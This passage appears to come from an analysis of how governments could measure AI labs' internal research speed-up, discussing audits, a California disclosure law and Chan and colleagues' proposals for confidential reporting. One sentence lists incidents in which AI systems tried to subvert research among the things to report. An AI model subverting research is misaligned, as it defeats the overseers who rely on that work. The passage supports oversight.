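Outside researchers can estimate staff numbers from LinkedIn and compute use from spending. Financial auditors can confirm how much a company spent on staff and chips, but ordinary accounts are unlikely to show whether those chips ran experiments or agents. A California law that Chan and colleagues cite requires large AI developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Such a description could be accurate without including any measurement of research speed.

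Governments could ask for the measurements in confidence, as Chan and colleagues recommend for compute use, the capital share, AI's part in major decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. Confidential reporting would partly address Anthropic's objection that publishing the causes of its speed-up would help competitors go faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could combine the figures into industry-wide totals, but a total could hide a sharp acceleration at one company, so regulators would need to see each company's figures separately, even if they published only the total.
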